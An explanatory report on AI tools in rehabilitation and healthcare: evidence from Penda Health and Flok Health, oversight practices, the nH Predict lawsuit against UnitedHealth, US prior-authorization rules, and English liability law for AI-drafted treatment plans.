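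In the main period, from 1 March to 18 April 2025, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to about 49%, so errors remained common. Pairs of doctors who rated the same record agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

In the first month after Penda installed the software, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance, and officers left many red alerts unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed officers how often they left alerts in red compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the software recorded alerts but did not show them.

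OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. An independent check of whether patients benefited was therefore especially valuable.

#### No clear change in recovery

A randomised trial provided that check. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. NIHR Birmingham BRC announced it on 26 June 2026 in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

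Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

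The tool did improve the written record. Expert doctors were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used it. Several explanations could reconcile this with the result for recovery. Most patients had infections or other short-term illnesses that might have got better under either plan. The researchers also designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. And the software may have improved officers' notes more than the care they gave.

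A rehabilitation service could reduce that last uncertainty by having someone examine the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* At two Nigerian clinics, health workers wrote a plan and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. Doctors who saw the same patients compared the two versions without knowing which was which, and the researchers also used laboratory tests. For exercise plans, a second physiotherapist could examine the patient and make the same blind comparison.

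AI Consult's design has a clear advantage for complex cases, because a professional sees the patient and forms a view before seeing the AI's feedback, which should reduce anchoring. But the model receives only what the officer has typed. In the 2025 study, raters found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits that ended with a green signal for treatment, so a green signal did not mean the plan could safely go unchecked. Penda's patients are also a poor guide to complex rehabilitation, since only 1.5% of those in the trial were over 55.

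### Automated care with escalation

In some digital physiotherapy services, software treats most patients without a professional reviewing each plan. Flok Health, a British company, offers such a service for back pain and sciatica. *NHS Lothian Trial AI Digital Back Pain Clinic* (Smith-Garrett, 2026) describes a pilot in Scotland in which patients have interactive video appointments on a phone app. The software assesses them, then provides exercises, education, coaching and mindfulness-based therapy.

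Patients at the AI clinic described in Digital Health's *AI physio clinic more than halves NHS back pain waiting list* see recorded footage of a human physiotherapist. Recorded footage should be easier to check in advance than the answers of a chatbot, which writes a new one each time, but the software can still choose the wrong exercise for a patient.

According to an NHS contract notice on Find a Tender, the UK government's procurement site, the company Flok "will fully manage eligible patients" with low back pain or sciatica, so that the NHS trust no longer has to manage them in its usual service. Patients can refer themselves, be referred by a clinician or transfer from the existing waiting list.

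#### What the figures cover

The best-known result comes from a 12-week trial with Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust in 2025. The BBC's *AI physio app halves wait list for back pain treatment* attributes a 55% cut in waiting lists to the trial. *AI-powered physiotherapy clinic given thumbs-up by MSK patients* (McMillan, 2025) attributes a similar claim to the company and reports that most users rated the service at least as good as face-to-face physiotherapy.

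HISES's *Initial Flok Health data revealed from Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust pilot* reports that the digital clinic managed 98% of referred patients and saved 856 hours of clinicians' time a month. The other 2% needed or asked for a transfer to face-to-face care.

These figures describe access, satisfaction and workload, but not whether patients recovered as well as they would have with a physiotherapist. A waiting list shrinks when patients move to another service, whether or not they recover there. The low transfer rate could mean that the software suited nearly everyone, or that some patients gave up or had a problem the software missed. To find out, an evaluator would need to follow everyone referred, including those who stopped using the app, and compare them with similar patients in ordinary care.

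The figures also come from the company and an NHS trust that used its service, not from an independent comparison. HISES, an innovation organisation involved in the Scottish pilot, said the evaluation there was under way and preliminary results were promising. Salmon (2025), in *AI physiotherapy app halves NHS back pain waits in pilot scheme*, reports that Flok has approval from England's care regulator and certification as a medical device. Those checks cover whether the company may provide the service and do not replace a trial of patient outcomes.

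Sword Health, a digital physiotherapy company, has traditionally given each patient a physical therapist who oversees the programme. Results from such a service cannot show how patients would do with software alone, so comparisons of "AI physiotherapy" products need to account for what the professional does and how often.

### Deciding who needs a professional

Any service that does not fully assess every patient needs rules for escalation. The main triggers are exclusion criteria, warning signs, failure to progress and a request from the patient. The table gives invented examples for a back pain service.

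| Trigger | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion criteria | The patient is pregnant or has recently had back surgery | The referral leaves this out |
| Warning signs | The patient has new numbness around the groin or cannot control their bladder, and needs emergency care | The software does not ask, or the patient misunderstands the question |
| Failure to progress | The patient cannot walk further or work longer after four weeks | The patient stops using the app, and the service assumes they have recovered |
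| Patient request | The patient asks to see a physiotherapist | The option is hard to find, or the patient expects to wait months |

Exclusion criteria work only if the service has the right information at the start. In Boston, Brodeur and colleagues excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Two people passed this screening but met the exclusion criteria once they began chatting with AMIE, because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason in their record. A service should therefore apply its exclusion criteria again during the conversation and at later visits.

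Complexity is also difficult to define in terms that a receptionist or a computer can apply. In the NHS medication study, age and simple counts of medicines and conditions only weakly predicted the model's errors, so the entry questions should also cover interactions. A back pain service could ask whether the patient has to lift or care for anyone, whether another clinician has told them to avoid any activity, and whether their job offers work they could do now. The hospital cleaner might look like a routine knee patient if the form covered only his operation.

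Another option is to escalate when the AI system cannot answer. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India, which sends questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer that the service can reuse. This is a sensible way to handle questions that the system flags as outside its knowledge, but it will not catch confident mistakes, which the model in the NHS study often made.

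For triggers to be useful, the service needs to decide who receives each kind of alert, how quickly they must act and who covers nights and holidays. A patient with possible nerve compression, for example, cannot wait until Monday for a physiotherapist to read the alert. For less urgent cases, the service has to keep some ordinary appointments free, or escalated patients will just join a waiting list.

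### A worked example of reviewers' time

Suppose a rehabilitation service sends out 1,000 AI-drafted plans a week, 200 of them for complex cases. Fifty of the 1,000 plans contain serious errors, and 40 of those 50 are for complex cases. These numbers are invented.

The service could have a professional spend three minutes on every plan, which would take 50 hours in total. If these reviews catch 60% of the serious errors, they miss 20.

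Alternatively, professionals could spend 15 minutes assessing each complex case and three minutes checking a random 5% of the other plans. The assessments would take 50 hours and the checks two hours. If an assessment catches 90% of errors and a quick check still catches 60%, about 14 errors would be missed.

| Arrangement | Hours | Errors missed in complex cases | Errors missed in other cases | Total missed |
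|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute review of every plan | 50 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Full assessment of complex cases and a 5% check of the rest | 52 | 4 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| The same, but with a quarter of complex cases misrouted | 39.6 | 12.7 | 9.7 | 22.4 |

In the last row, the service mistakes a quarter of the complex cases for simple ones. Fifty complex plans, including ten with serious errors, then get no review beyond the 5% check. The total rises to about 22, which is worse than reviewing every plan quickly. With these numbers, targeting complex cases is better only if the service misroutes fewer than about 18% of them.

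Misrouting also reduces the reviewers' weekly workload from 52 hours to about 40, so a manager who tracked only staff time might think the service had become more efficient.

The 5% check would reveal misrouting sooner if reviewers recorded whether each case should have had a full assessment, as well as any serious errors. They would then find two or three misrouted cases every week. If they recorded only serious errors, they would find an average of 0.6 a week with misrouting and 0.3 without it, a difference that could take months to notice.

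The answer depends heavily on how well each kind of review works. If quick reviews missed two-thirds of errors, as the doctors did in Biro's experiment, reviewing everything would let about 33 errors through, while the targeted arrangement would still miss about 14. But a 15-minute assessment must catch at least about three-quarters of the errors in complex cases to be worthwhile. Rereading the same record might not achieve that, so the time is better spent talking to the patient, examining them or calling their workplace.

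The totals also don't show that targeted review shifts some risk from complex cases to simple ones. Compared with quick review of everything, it misses 12 fewer errors in complex cases but about six more in simple ones. That may be worthwhile if errors do more harm to complex patients, but the service should make the choice deliberately. The example also assumes that reviewers never make a plan worse, which the AMIE study gives good reason to doubt.

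### Plans that patients and employers bring

A service also has to deal with AI advice it did not produce. A patient may arrive with an exercise programme from a chatbot, or an employer may send a return-to-work plan and ask a physiotherapist to sign it.

The clinician should first ask whether the patient has started the plan and whether anything has got worse. If the patient is willing to share the whole conversation, their request can be more informative than the AI's answer, because it may show that the patient supplied the diagnosis, as the runner with supposed shin splints did.

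After that, the clinician can assess the patient much as usual before going through the plan in detail, again to avoid anchoring on it. If the patient likes the programme and most of it is safe, changing two exercises may work better than replacing it with an exercise sheet they won't follow. The clinician should record which parts they agreed to and which they advised the patient to stop, since the patient will reasonably treat the agreed version as professional advice.

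An employer's plan may contain details the clinic lacks, such as shift times and carton weights. The clinician can compare these with the worker's certified capacity and ask the worker whether they are accurate. The worker must consent before the clinician adds any medical information. If the plan goes beyond the current certificate, the employer needs a new assessment, and a signature on the plan should not replace it.

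When there is no time for a proper review, telling the patient that nobody has checked the plan and booking an appointment is safer than glancing at the plan and saying it looks fine. If the patient mentions a warning sign, or the plan involves stopping a medicine, the service should escalate the case like any other urgent concern.

### How Penda Health manages the software

Under any arrangement, someone has to decide whether the software is safe to use and keep checking that it still is. Penda is a useful example because it has published much of this work. It also had to rely heavily on its own checks during the trial because Kenya's medical device regulator had decided the tool was outside its remit.

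#### Approval before use

Penda started with a version that gave feedback only when an officer asked for it. Its quality team then audited 100 randomly chosen cases, comparing the record before the AI's response with the final record. One case had too little documentation to judge. Of the other 99 responses, the team rated 85 as good or outstanding, 14 as neutral and none as harmful.

An audit of 99 cases can miss uncommon problems. In the later trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This rate is not directly comparable with the audit result, because the software had changed and the panel looked only at red alerts. But it is a reason to follow a clean audit of this size with a cautious launch and further checks.

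Before introducing the new version, Penda's clinical and IT staff tried to make it fail, a practice called red-teaming. They also built a "shadow mode", in which the software processes real visits and stores its alerts without showing them to anyone. Before any patient sees AI advice, a rehabilitation service could use shadow mode to compare the AI's plans with those its physiotherapists wrote, and find out how often the software misses a fall or a caring responsibility.

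#### A named clinical safety lead

Korom and colleagues report that Penda's clinical quality team was responsible for much of the safety work. A service should also name one clinician who has the final say on whether the software is safe to use. Otherwise, a physiotherapist who notices several bad plans may tell the supplier, the IT department and a manager, and each may assume that another is dealing with the problem. The named clinician needs enough time for the work and should not have a bonus tied to the product's success. Whether that clinician is also legally responsible is a separate matter.

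#### Logs of edits and overrides

Penda's system handles more than 8,000 calls a day and stores the information sent to the model, the model's response and the final record for each one. Managers use this data to calculate the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check still raised a serious concern. The rate helped them find officers who were not seeing the alerts or not reading them.

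Scoring officers only on whether they follow alerts could also push them to follow bad advice, because an officer who correctly rejects a red alert scores worse than one who follows it. In the trial, officers fully followed 195 of the 1,000 alerts that the panel reviewed, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 cases, so there was much to learn from the logs, but experts had to read the cases to identify which overrides were mistakes.

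A service that reviews AI advice before release can do the equivalent by storing the AI draft beside the version the patient received, with a short reason for each important change. The same audit should also include a sample of unedited plans. If a reviewer approves 200 plans in a row without a change, the software may be excellent, or the reviewer may have developed automation bias.

#### Incident reports

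Any member of Penda's staff can report harm or a near miss, and the quality team reviews every report. For patients whose officer had AI Consult, reviewers ask whether its advice caused the problem, failed to prevent it or would have prevented it if the officer had acted on it. For other patients, they use the shadow alerts to assess whether AI Consult would have helped. Korom and colleagues found no report in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm.

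Such a system depends on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with the visit. Penda also phones patients after eight days, but only about 39% of those in the 2025 study answered. Rehabilitation harms can take longer to appear. If a patient follows a plan and returns to heavy lifting too early, the injury may recur two months later, and the patient may go to another clinic. A service should therefore ask about setbacks at planned reviews and give patients and employers an easy way to report them.

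#### Re-testing after updates

AI Consult can run on different models without a redesign, but a new model may give different advice in response to the same instructions. Agweyu and colleagues kept the instructions under version control so that researchers could identify which wording was in use. It is less clear which model was in use, because they describe it as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, yet enrolment began on 22 April. Either the date is wrong or the model changed during the trial.

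In Boston, the researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 patients because replies had become too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality. When a model changes in routine care, the service should repeat the tests that the first model passed, including every case that has caused an incident. It can then run the new model in shadow mode for a week or two. It also needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes in advance.

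#### Switching the system off

During the trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data, including an early check after the first 1,000 patients. It could recommend changing, suspending or ending the study. Investigators had to report serious adverse events to the board within 48 hours of learning about them. Routine services rarely have such a board, so the safety lead needs the authority to stop the software immediately and explain the decision afterwards.

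Using that authority also has to be practical. Penda's clinics could turn off AI Consult and continue seeing patients because the officers still examined people and wrote the plans. An automated service has fewer clinicians ready to take over. If Flok's software had to stop, the Cambridgeshire trust would need five or six full-time clinicians to cover the 856 hours a month that the software reportedly saved, and it might no longer employ them. Before such a service begins, the contract should specify who would contact current patients if it stopped, who would take over their care and how soon the first appointments would be available.

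## What happens when an insurer's system recommends how much rehabilitation a patient gets?

An insurer's decision to stop paying for rehabilitation is harder for patients to ignore than a bad exercise plan, because few can afford to continue without coverage. The best-documented dispute over software in such decisions concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long an American patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used the software in place of doctors to end coverage. The company says the software only helps staff plan care, and no court has yet decided who is right.

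### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many members choose a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides their benefits. These insurers often require prior authorization, which is approval before a patient receives a service. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports that 95% of Medicare Advantage members in 2026 are in plans that require it for stays in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or rehabilitation, often after a hospital stay. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per skilled nursing stay in 2023, so insurers can save a lot by refusing or shortening one.

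Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs skilled care every day and, in practice, can get it only there. Someone therefore has to judge when the patient could manage at home or with less frequent therapy.

naviHealth has managed these reviews for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. UnitedHealth Group explains in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), that nH Predict estimates the length of stay, the intensity of therapy and how much function the patient is likely to regain. It also estimates the risk of a return to hospital and the help the patient will need after discharge, and shows where similar patients went next.

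The insurer's tool makes a statistical prediction rather than using a language model to write a plan. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article by a critic of the insurance industry, says that the tool compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. The health news outlet STAT, which first investigated the tool in 2023, reported that the comparison uses the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function.

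Past stays show when patients left, which may not be when they were ready. One patient may have gone home early because an insurer stopped paying, while another stayed an extra week waiting for a ramp at home. A prediction based on these stays would reflect both the early discharge and the delay.

### How an estimate could become a target

According to UnitedHealth Group, about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients during their stays. A coordinator can approve more days, but if the coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. The company says only these doctors can deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

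Coordinators use the tool when choosing the date of each review. On that date, they collect the facility's records and either approve more days or refer the case to a medical director. The company says coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the final date. Even so, the tool's estimate can influence when a patient first risks losing coverage, even if the doctor who makes the decision never sees it. The estimate can also help families prepare, for example by ordering a shower chair before the likely discharge date.

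The more serious allegation is that managers turned the estimate into a target. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* says STAT reported on internal documents in which managers set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. HEALTH CARE un-covered dates the goal to 2023 and adds that staff who missed it risked discipline.

The effect of such a goal depends largely on whether it applied to each patient or to the average across many. A coordinator could meet an average target and still let one person stay for two months, but a target for each patient would leave almost no room for individual differences, whoever signed the final decision.

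### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023. According to Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth restricted employees from deviating from nH Predict's recommendations and knew that the tool had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies everything it does not expressly admit.

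| Issue | What the plaintiffs allege | What UnitedHealth admits or says | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of nH Predict | It replaced doctors' decisions about coverage | It helps staff plan care, and doctors make every denial | Left for later |
| Targets for staff | Employees could not freely depart from the predictions | Denies this | The company must disclose documents on coordinators' and medical directors' evaluation, pay and discipline |
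| Accuracy | The error rate is 90% | Denies this | No finding |
| Mr Lokken | The insurer stopped paying while he still needed care | Admits that he had the fractures, received therapy in July 2022 and appealed, and that his plan did not cover services after the denial | No finding |

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court will examine whether they did. It will not directly decide whether Mr Lokken needed more therapy.

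In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents on how nH Predict works, its intended benefits and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also identify the members of its internal AI Review Board and hand over documents on projected savings from buying naviHealth. It does not have to disclose the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the tool, so the case may reveal a lot about how UnitedHealth used nH Predict but little about its accuracy.

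As of September 2026, the court had not allowed the plaintiffs to represent other patients as a class. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave them until 31 December to apply and set the trial-ready date at about 6 December 2027. Those dates may move, because on 1 September the court extended one of the plaintiffs' deadlines and asked both sides to propose further extensions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

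At that hearing, the court also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a "filed-rate" defence, the argument that courts should not award damages that would in effect change a price set through a regulator. The plaintiffs had objected that the company was more than a year late (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

### What the Senate found

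In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported on how often the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused prior authorization for post-acute care, which is care after a hospital stay, including in nursing facilities and rehabilitation hospitals. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of these requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each refused post-acute requests at about three times their overall refusal rate, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate.

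The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited the report as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The judge used this finding to explain why the plaintiffs should see older documents, and did not rule that the software caused the increase.

UnitedHealthcare gained naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, and any of these could have raised the rate. Insurers also relaxed prior authorization for part of 2020 because of the pandemic, which may have made that year's rate unusually low. The Senate's percentages cover requests to begin care, whereas Mr Lokken disputed when his coverage should end.

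### Why successful appeals do not give an error rate

More recently, the US health department's Office of Inspector General examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024 (*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). The 19 companies in the review covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

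The companies refused 12% of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. naviHealth handled half of all requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed refusals.

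Out of 1,000 requests, these percentages imply 120 refusals. Patients would appeal about 22 of them and win about 21. Nobody would appeal the other 98, so there would be no second decision on whether those refusals were right.

If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, the error rate could be anywhere from about 17%, if all 98 unchallenged refusals were right, to about 99%, if all of them were wrong. The "90% error rate" in the lawsuit is even less certain. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If that means 0.2% of denials were appealed, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%.

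People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate. But a confused patient who lives alone may have just as strong a case and nobody to help with the appeal. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was unreasonable. The hospital may have later sent better records, or the insurer may have decided a dispute would cost more than the stay.

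Even so, if nearly every appealed refusal is overturned, the first review probably has a serious problem. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused care they needed. Appeals do not automatically succeed, since insurers reversed 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital Association.

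The 97% figure is not evidence about nH Predict's accuracy, however, because by the company's account coordinators had stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, more than a year before these requests. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* nevertheless treats the reversals as a sign of how often algorithms or AI tools get decisions wrong. Independent doctors could measure that by reviewing a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, without knowing what the software had recommended.

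### How a correct average can be wrong for a patient

In an invented example, ten people enter a nursing facility after similar hip fractures, and a model predicts a 20-day stay for each. They actually need 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 20, 35 and 60 days before they can safely go home. The average is exactly 20 days, so comparing the average prediction with the average stay needed would show no error.

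The 20-day prediction is right for only one of the ten patients. Seven are ready earlier, and two need much longer. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 20, one of those two loses 15 days of necessary care and the other loses 40, and the seven early departures do not make up for that loss.

By day 20, the original prediction is also out of date. The two people who still need care will need it for another 27.5 days on average. A coordinator might conclude that a patient who has passed the predicted date is overdue for discharge, when the better conclusion is that the patient is recovering slowly. The next step is to find out why, since the patient may have an infection or, like the hospital cleaner, live on the third floor without a lift.

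Using the average as a limit could also make later predictions shorter. If coverage and care both stop at day 20, the average stay falls to 14.5 days, although nobody has recovered faster. A model trained on those shortened stays would predict 14.5 days for the next group. It is unknown whether nH Predict was trained on stays that an insurer had cut short, and UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the data behind the model.

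More detailed records would improve the predictions, but similar patients would still recover at different speeds. A tool could show this by giving a range, for example that six of these ten people were ready to leave within two weeks and two needed more than 20 days. That would help a family plan without making day 20 look like a deadline.

### What US rules now require of the reviewer

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage plans from January 2024. Insurers must consider the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal before the insurer issues it. LeadingAge notes that an insurer remains responsible even when it uses a contractor.

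CMS guidance from February 2024 covers a situation almost identical to the Lokken case. An insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay, but it cannot end coverage based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. In the example above, reaching day 20 would justify reassessing the two remaining patients, but not ending their coverage.

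Several states have added their own rules, including California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, and Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026. Arizona's law applies whether or not the insurer used AI to reach its provisional decision.

| Rule | What it demands of the human reviewer | Would it stop rapid approval of refusals in batches? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | A qualified professional must review the refusal, and the decision must reflect the patient's own history and records | It rules out relying on a prediction alone but sets no minimum time for a review |
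| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent health professional must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances | Approving a list of refusals unread would break the law, but a regulator would have to detect it |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | It comes closest to a ban on batches, but a director could still open each case for a few seconds |

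California also bars the software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and from basing its decision solely on a group dataset. A tool that used only the average stay of similar patients would break that rule. But federal law generally overrides such state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so patients in Mr Lokken's position depend mainly on the Medicare rules.

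A separate lawsuit against Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that speeds up payment. The plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

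Nobody could read a patient's history in one second, so each of the three rules would make a one-second review unlawful where it applies. Carelessness would be harder to prove in a slower review. A doctor who spends 40 seconds on each case may open the record, glance at the proposed refusal and sign it, much as some doctors approve AI drafts without checking them. Regulators could make this easier to detect by requiring insurers to log how long each review took, which documents the doctor opened and which fact about the patient justified the refusal.

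These rules also concern refusals, so they don't directly limit how an insurer uses a prediction to schedule reviews. Two patients with identical needs could still have their first reviews on day 10 and day 25 because the software's estimates for them differed.

### Medicare's own test of AI review

Prior authorization used to be rare in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, CMS began testing it with AI in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The model covers selected treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse, including steroid injections into the spine for pain, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis. It does not cover stays in nursing facilities.

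Technology companies review treatment requests, using AI to help find those that don't meet Medicare's criteria. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The payment arrangement is the weakness, because the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they prevent unnecessary treatment. CMS plans to audit them and adjust their pay for quality, but a company can still earn more by refusing more requests.

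Lower spending would therefore not by itself show that WISeR works. If reviewers refuse 100 spinal injections, Medicare saves the same amount whether those patients get better with exercise or spend the next three months in pain. CMS would need to follow the patients who were refused, including those who never asked again, and compare them with similar patients in other states. It should also report how often clinicians rejected the software's recommendation to refuse.

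### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation insurers use similar but often simpler predictions. Many consult published tables that give a typical number of days off work for each diagnosis and type of job. Some also use software to sort new claims by likely complexity. The Hong Kong system that flagged unusually long sick leave is a tool of this kind.

icare, which runs the main workers' compensation insurance scheme in New South Wales, adopted automated sorting in 2018 as part of a new way of managing claims. An independent review led by Janet Dore in 2019 linked the new approach to worse return-to-work rates. It had also changed staffing and moved most new claims to a single company, so the review could not show how much of the decline came from the software.

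Texas has an unusually direct rule on how insurers can use average recovery times. They must use a standard table of these times, but the rule treats the figures as points for reviewing a case, not deadlines for returning to work. An insurer cannot cut a worker's income benefits solely because recovery has taken longer than the table's figure. The rule predates the current debate about AI but would work just as well for predictions from newer software.

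California's SB 1120 does not cover workers' compensation, but the state's Labor Code has a similar safeguard. Under it, only a licensed physician competent to judge the clinical question may refuse or reduce treatment as medically unnecessary.

These safeguards protect benefits and treatment but do not require anyone to check whether the employer can offer suitable duties. A doctor could follow every rule above and still approve a return date for the warehouse picker without knowing that the only light job was at night.

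## Who is responsible for AI advice, and what do the rules require?

Professional bodies hold clinicians responsible for the AI advice they use. If that advice causes harm, the law can also hold the health service, the developer and the patient's employer responsible. A court deciding on compensation considers different questions from a regulator deciding whether a physiotherapist is fit to practise.

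### One harmful plan in an English court

Suppose an NHS trust uses an AI tool to draft rehabilitation plans. A hospital cleaner has a knee replacement, and his referral lists his diabetes and blood thinner but not his numb feet. The tool recommends that he return to normal duties ten weeks after the operation. A physiotherapist with 20 drafts to check that hour approves the plan without seeing him. His employer, a cleaning company, puts him on the night shift, where he falls while mopping a staircase. He injures his head and bleeds badly because of the blood thinner.

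England has no special liability law for AI. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published a statement on how existing law applies. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues) covers unintended harm. The statement does not bind the courts, but Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) notes that judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

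According to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms*, contracts will usually settle who pays within an AI supply chain, and negligence law will cover most other cases. An NHS patient normally has no contract with the trust, so the cleaner would have to prove negligence by showing that someone owed him a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused his injury.

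#### The physiotherapist

The usual standard for clinicians is the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. A clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have accepted what she did, provided their view is logical. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the test still applies when clinicians use AI. Other physiotherapists would therefore give evidence on whether a competent colleague would send a man with diabetes back to cleaning stairs without testing the feeling in his feet.

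The physiotherapist could not defend herself just by pointing to the AI's recommendation. The taskforce's examples of possible negligence include using an untested tool without proper checks and failing to notice errors in its output. But a professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI, as when a radiologist ignores an accurate and affordable tool for finding tumours. That risk is probably small in rehabilitation for now, because there is little evidence that patients recover better with AI-written plans.

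The cleaner must also show that proper care would have prevented the fall. A short test would have revealed the numbness, and a reasonable physiotherapist would then have changed the plan. If the stairs were so slippery that anyone would have fallen, this part of his claim would be much weaker.

#### The NHS trust

In practice, the cleaner would probably sue the trust, because an employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence at work (vicarious liability). This does not cover the software's own mistakes, because AI is not a legal person.

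The trust may also have been negligent itself, for example by allowing three minutes per plan or by introducing the tool without testing it. Clyde & Co says that NHS trusts using AI will have a "non-delegable" duty of care, which means that a trust stays responsible even if it gives the work to somebody else. If the trust had sent the cleaner to an outside company's digital clinic, it might still have to compensate him for careless treatment there. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce expanded its analysis of these duties in the final statement.

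It is less clear what happens if everyone took reasonable care and the software still produced a harmful plan. In Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*, Brett Dixon of the Law Society lists harm without evidence of negligence among the remaining uncertainties.

An NHS indemnity scheme, rather than the physiotherapist, would normally pay any compensation. She could still face an investigation by the Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC), which can restrict or end her right to practise. A self-employed physiotherapist would depend on her own insurance. The Chartered Society of Physiotherapy considers AI use within the scope of physiotherapy practice, but its members' liability policy does not specifically address AI.

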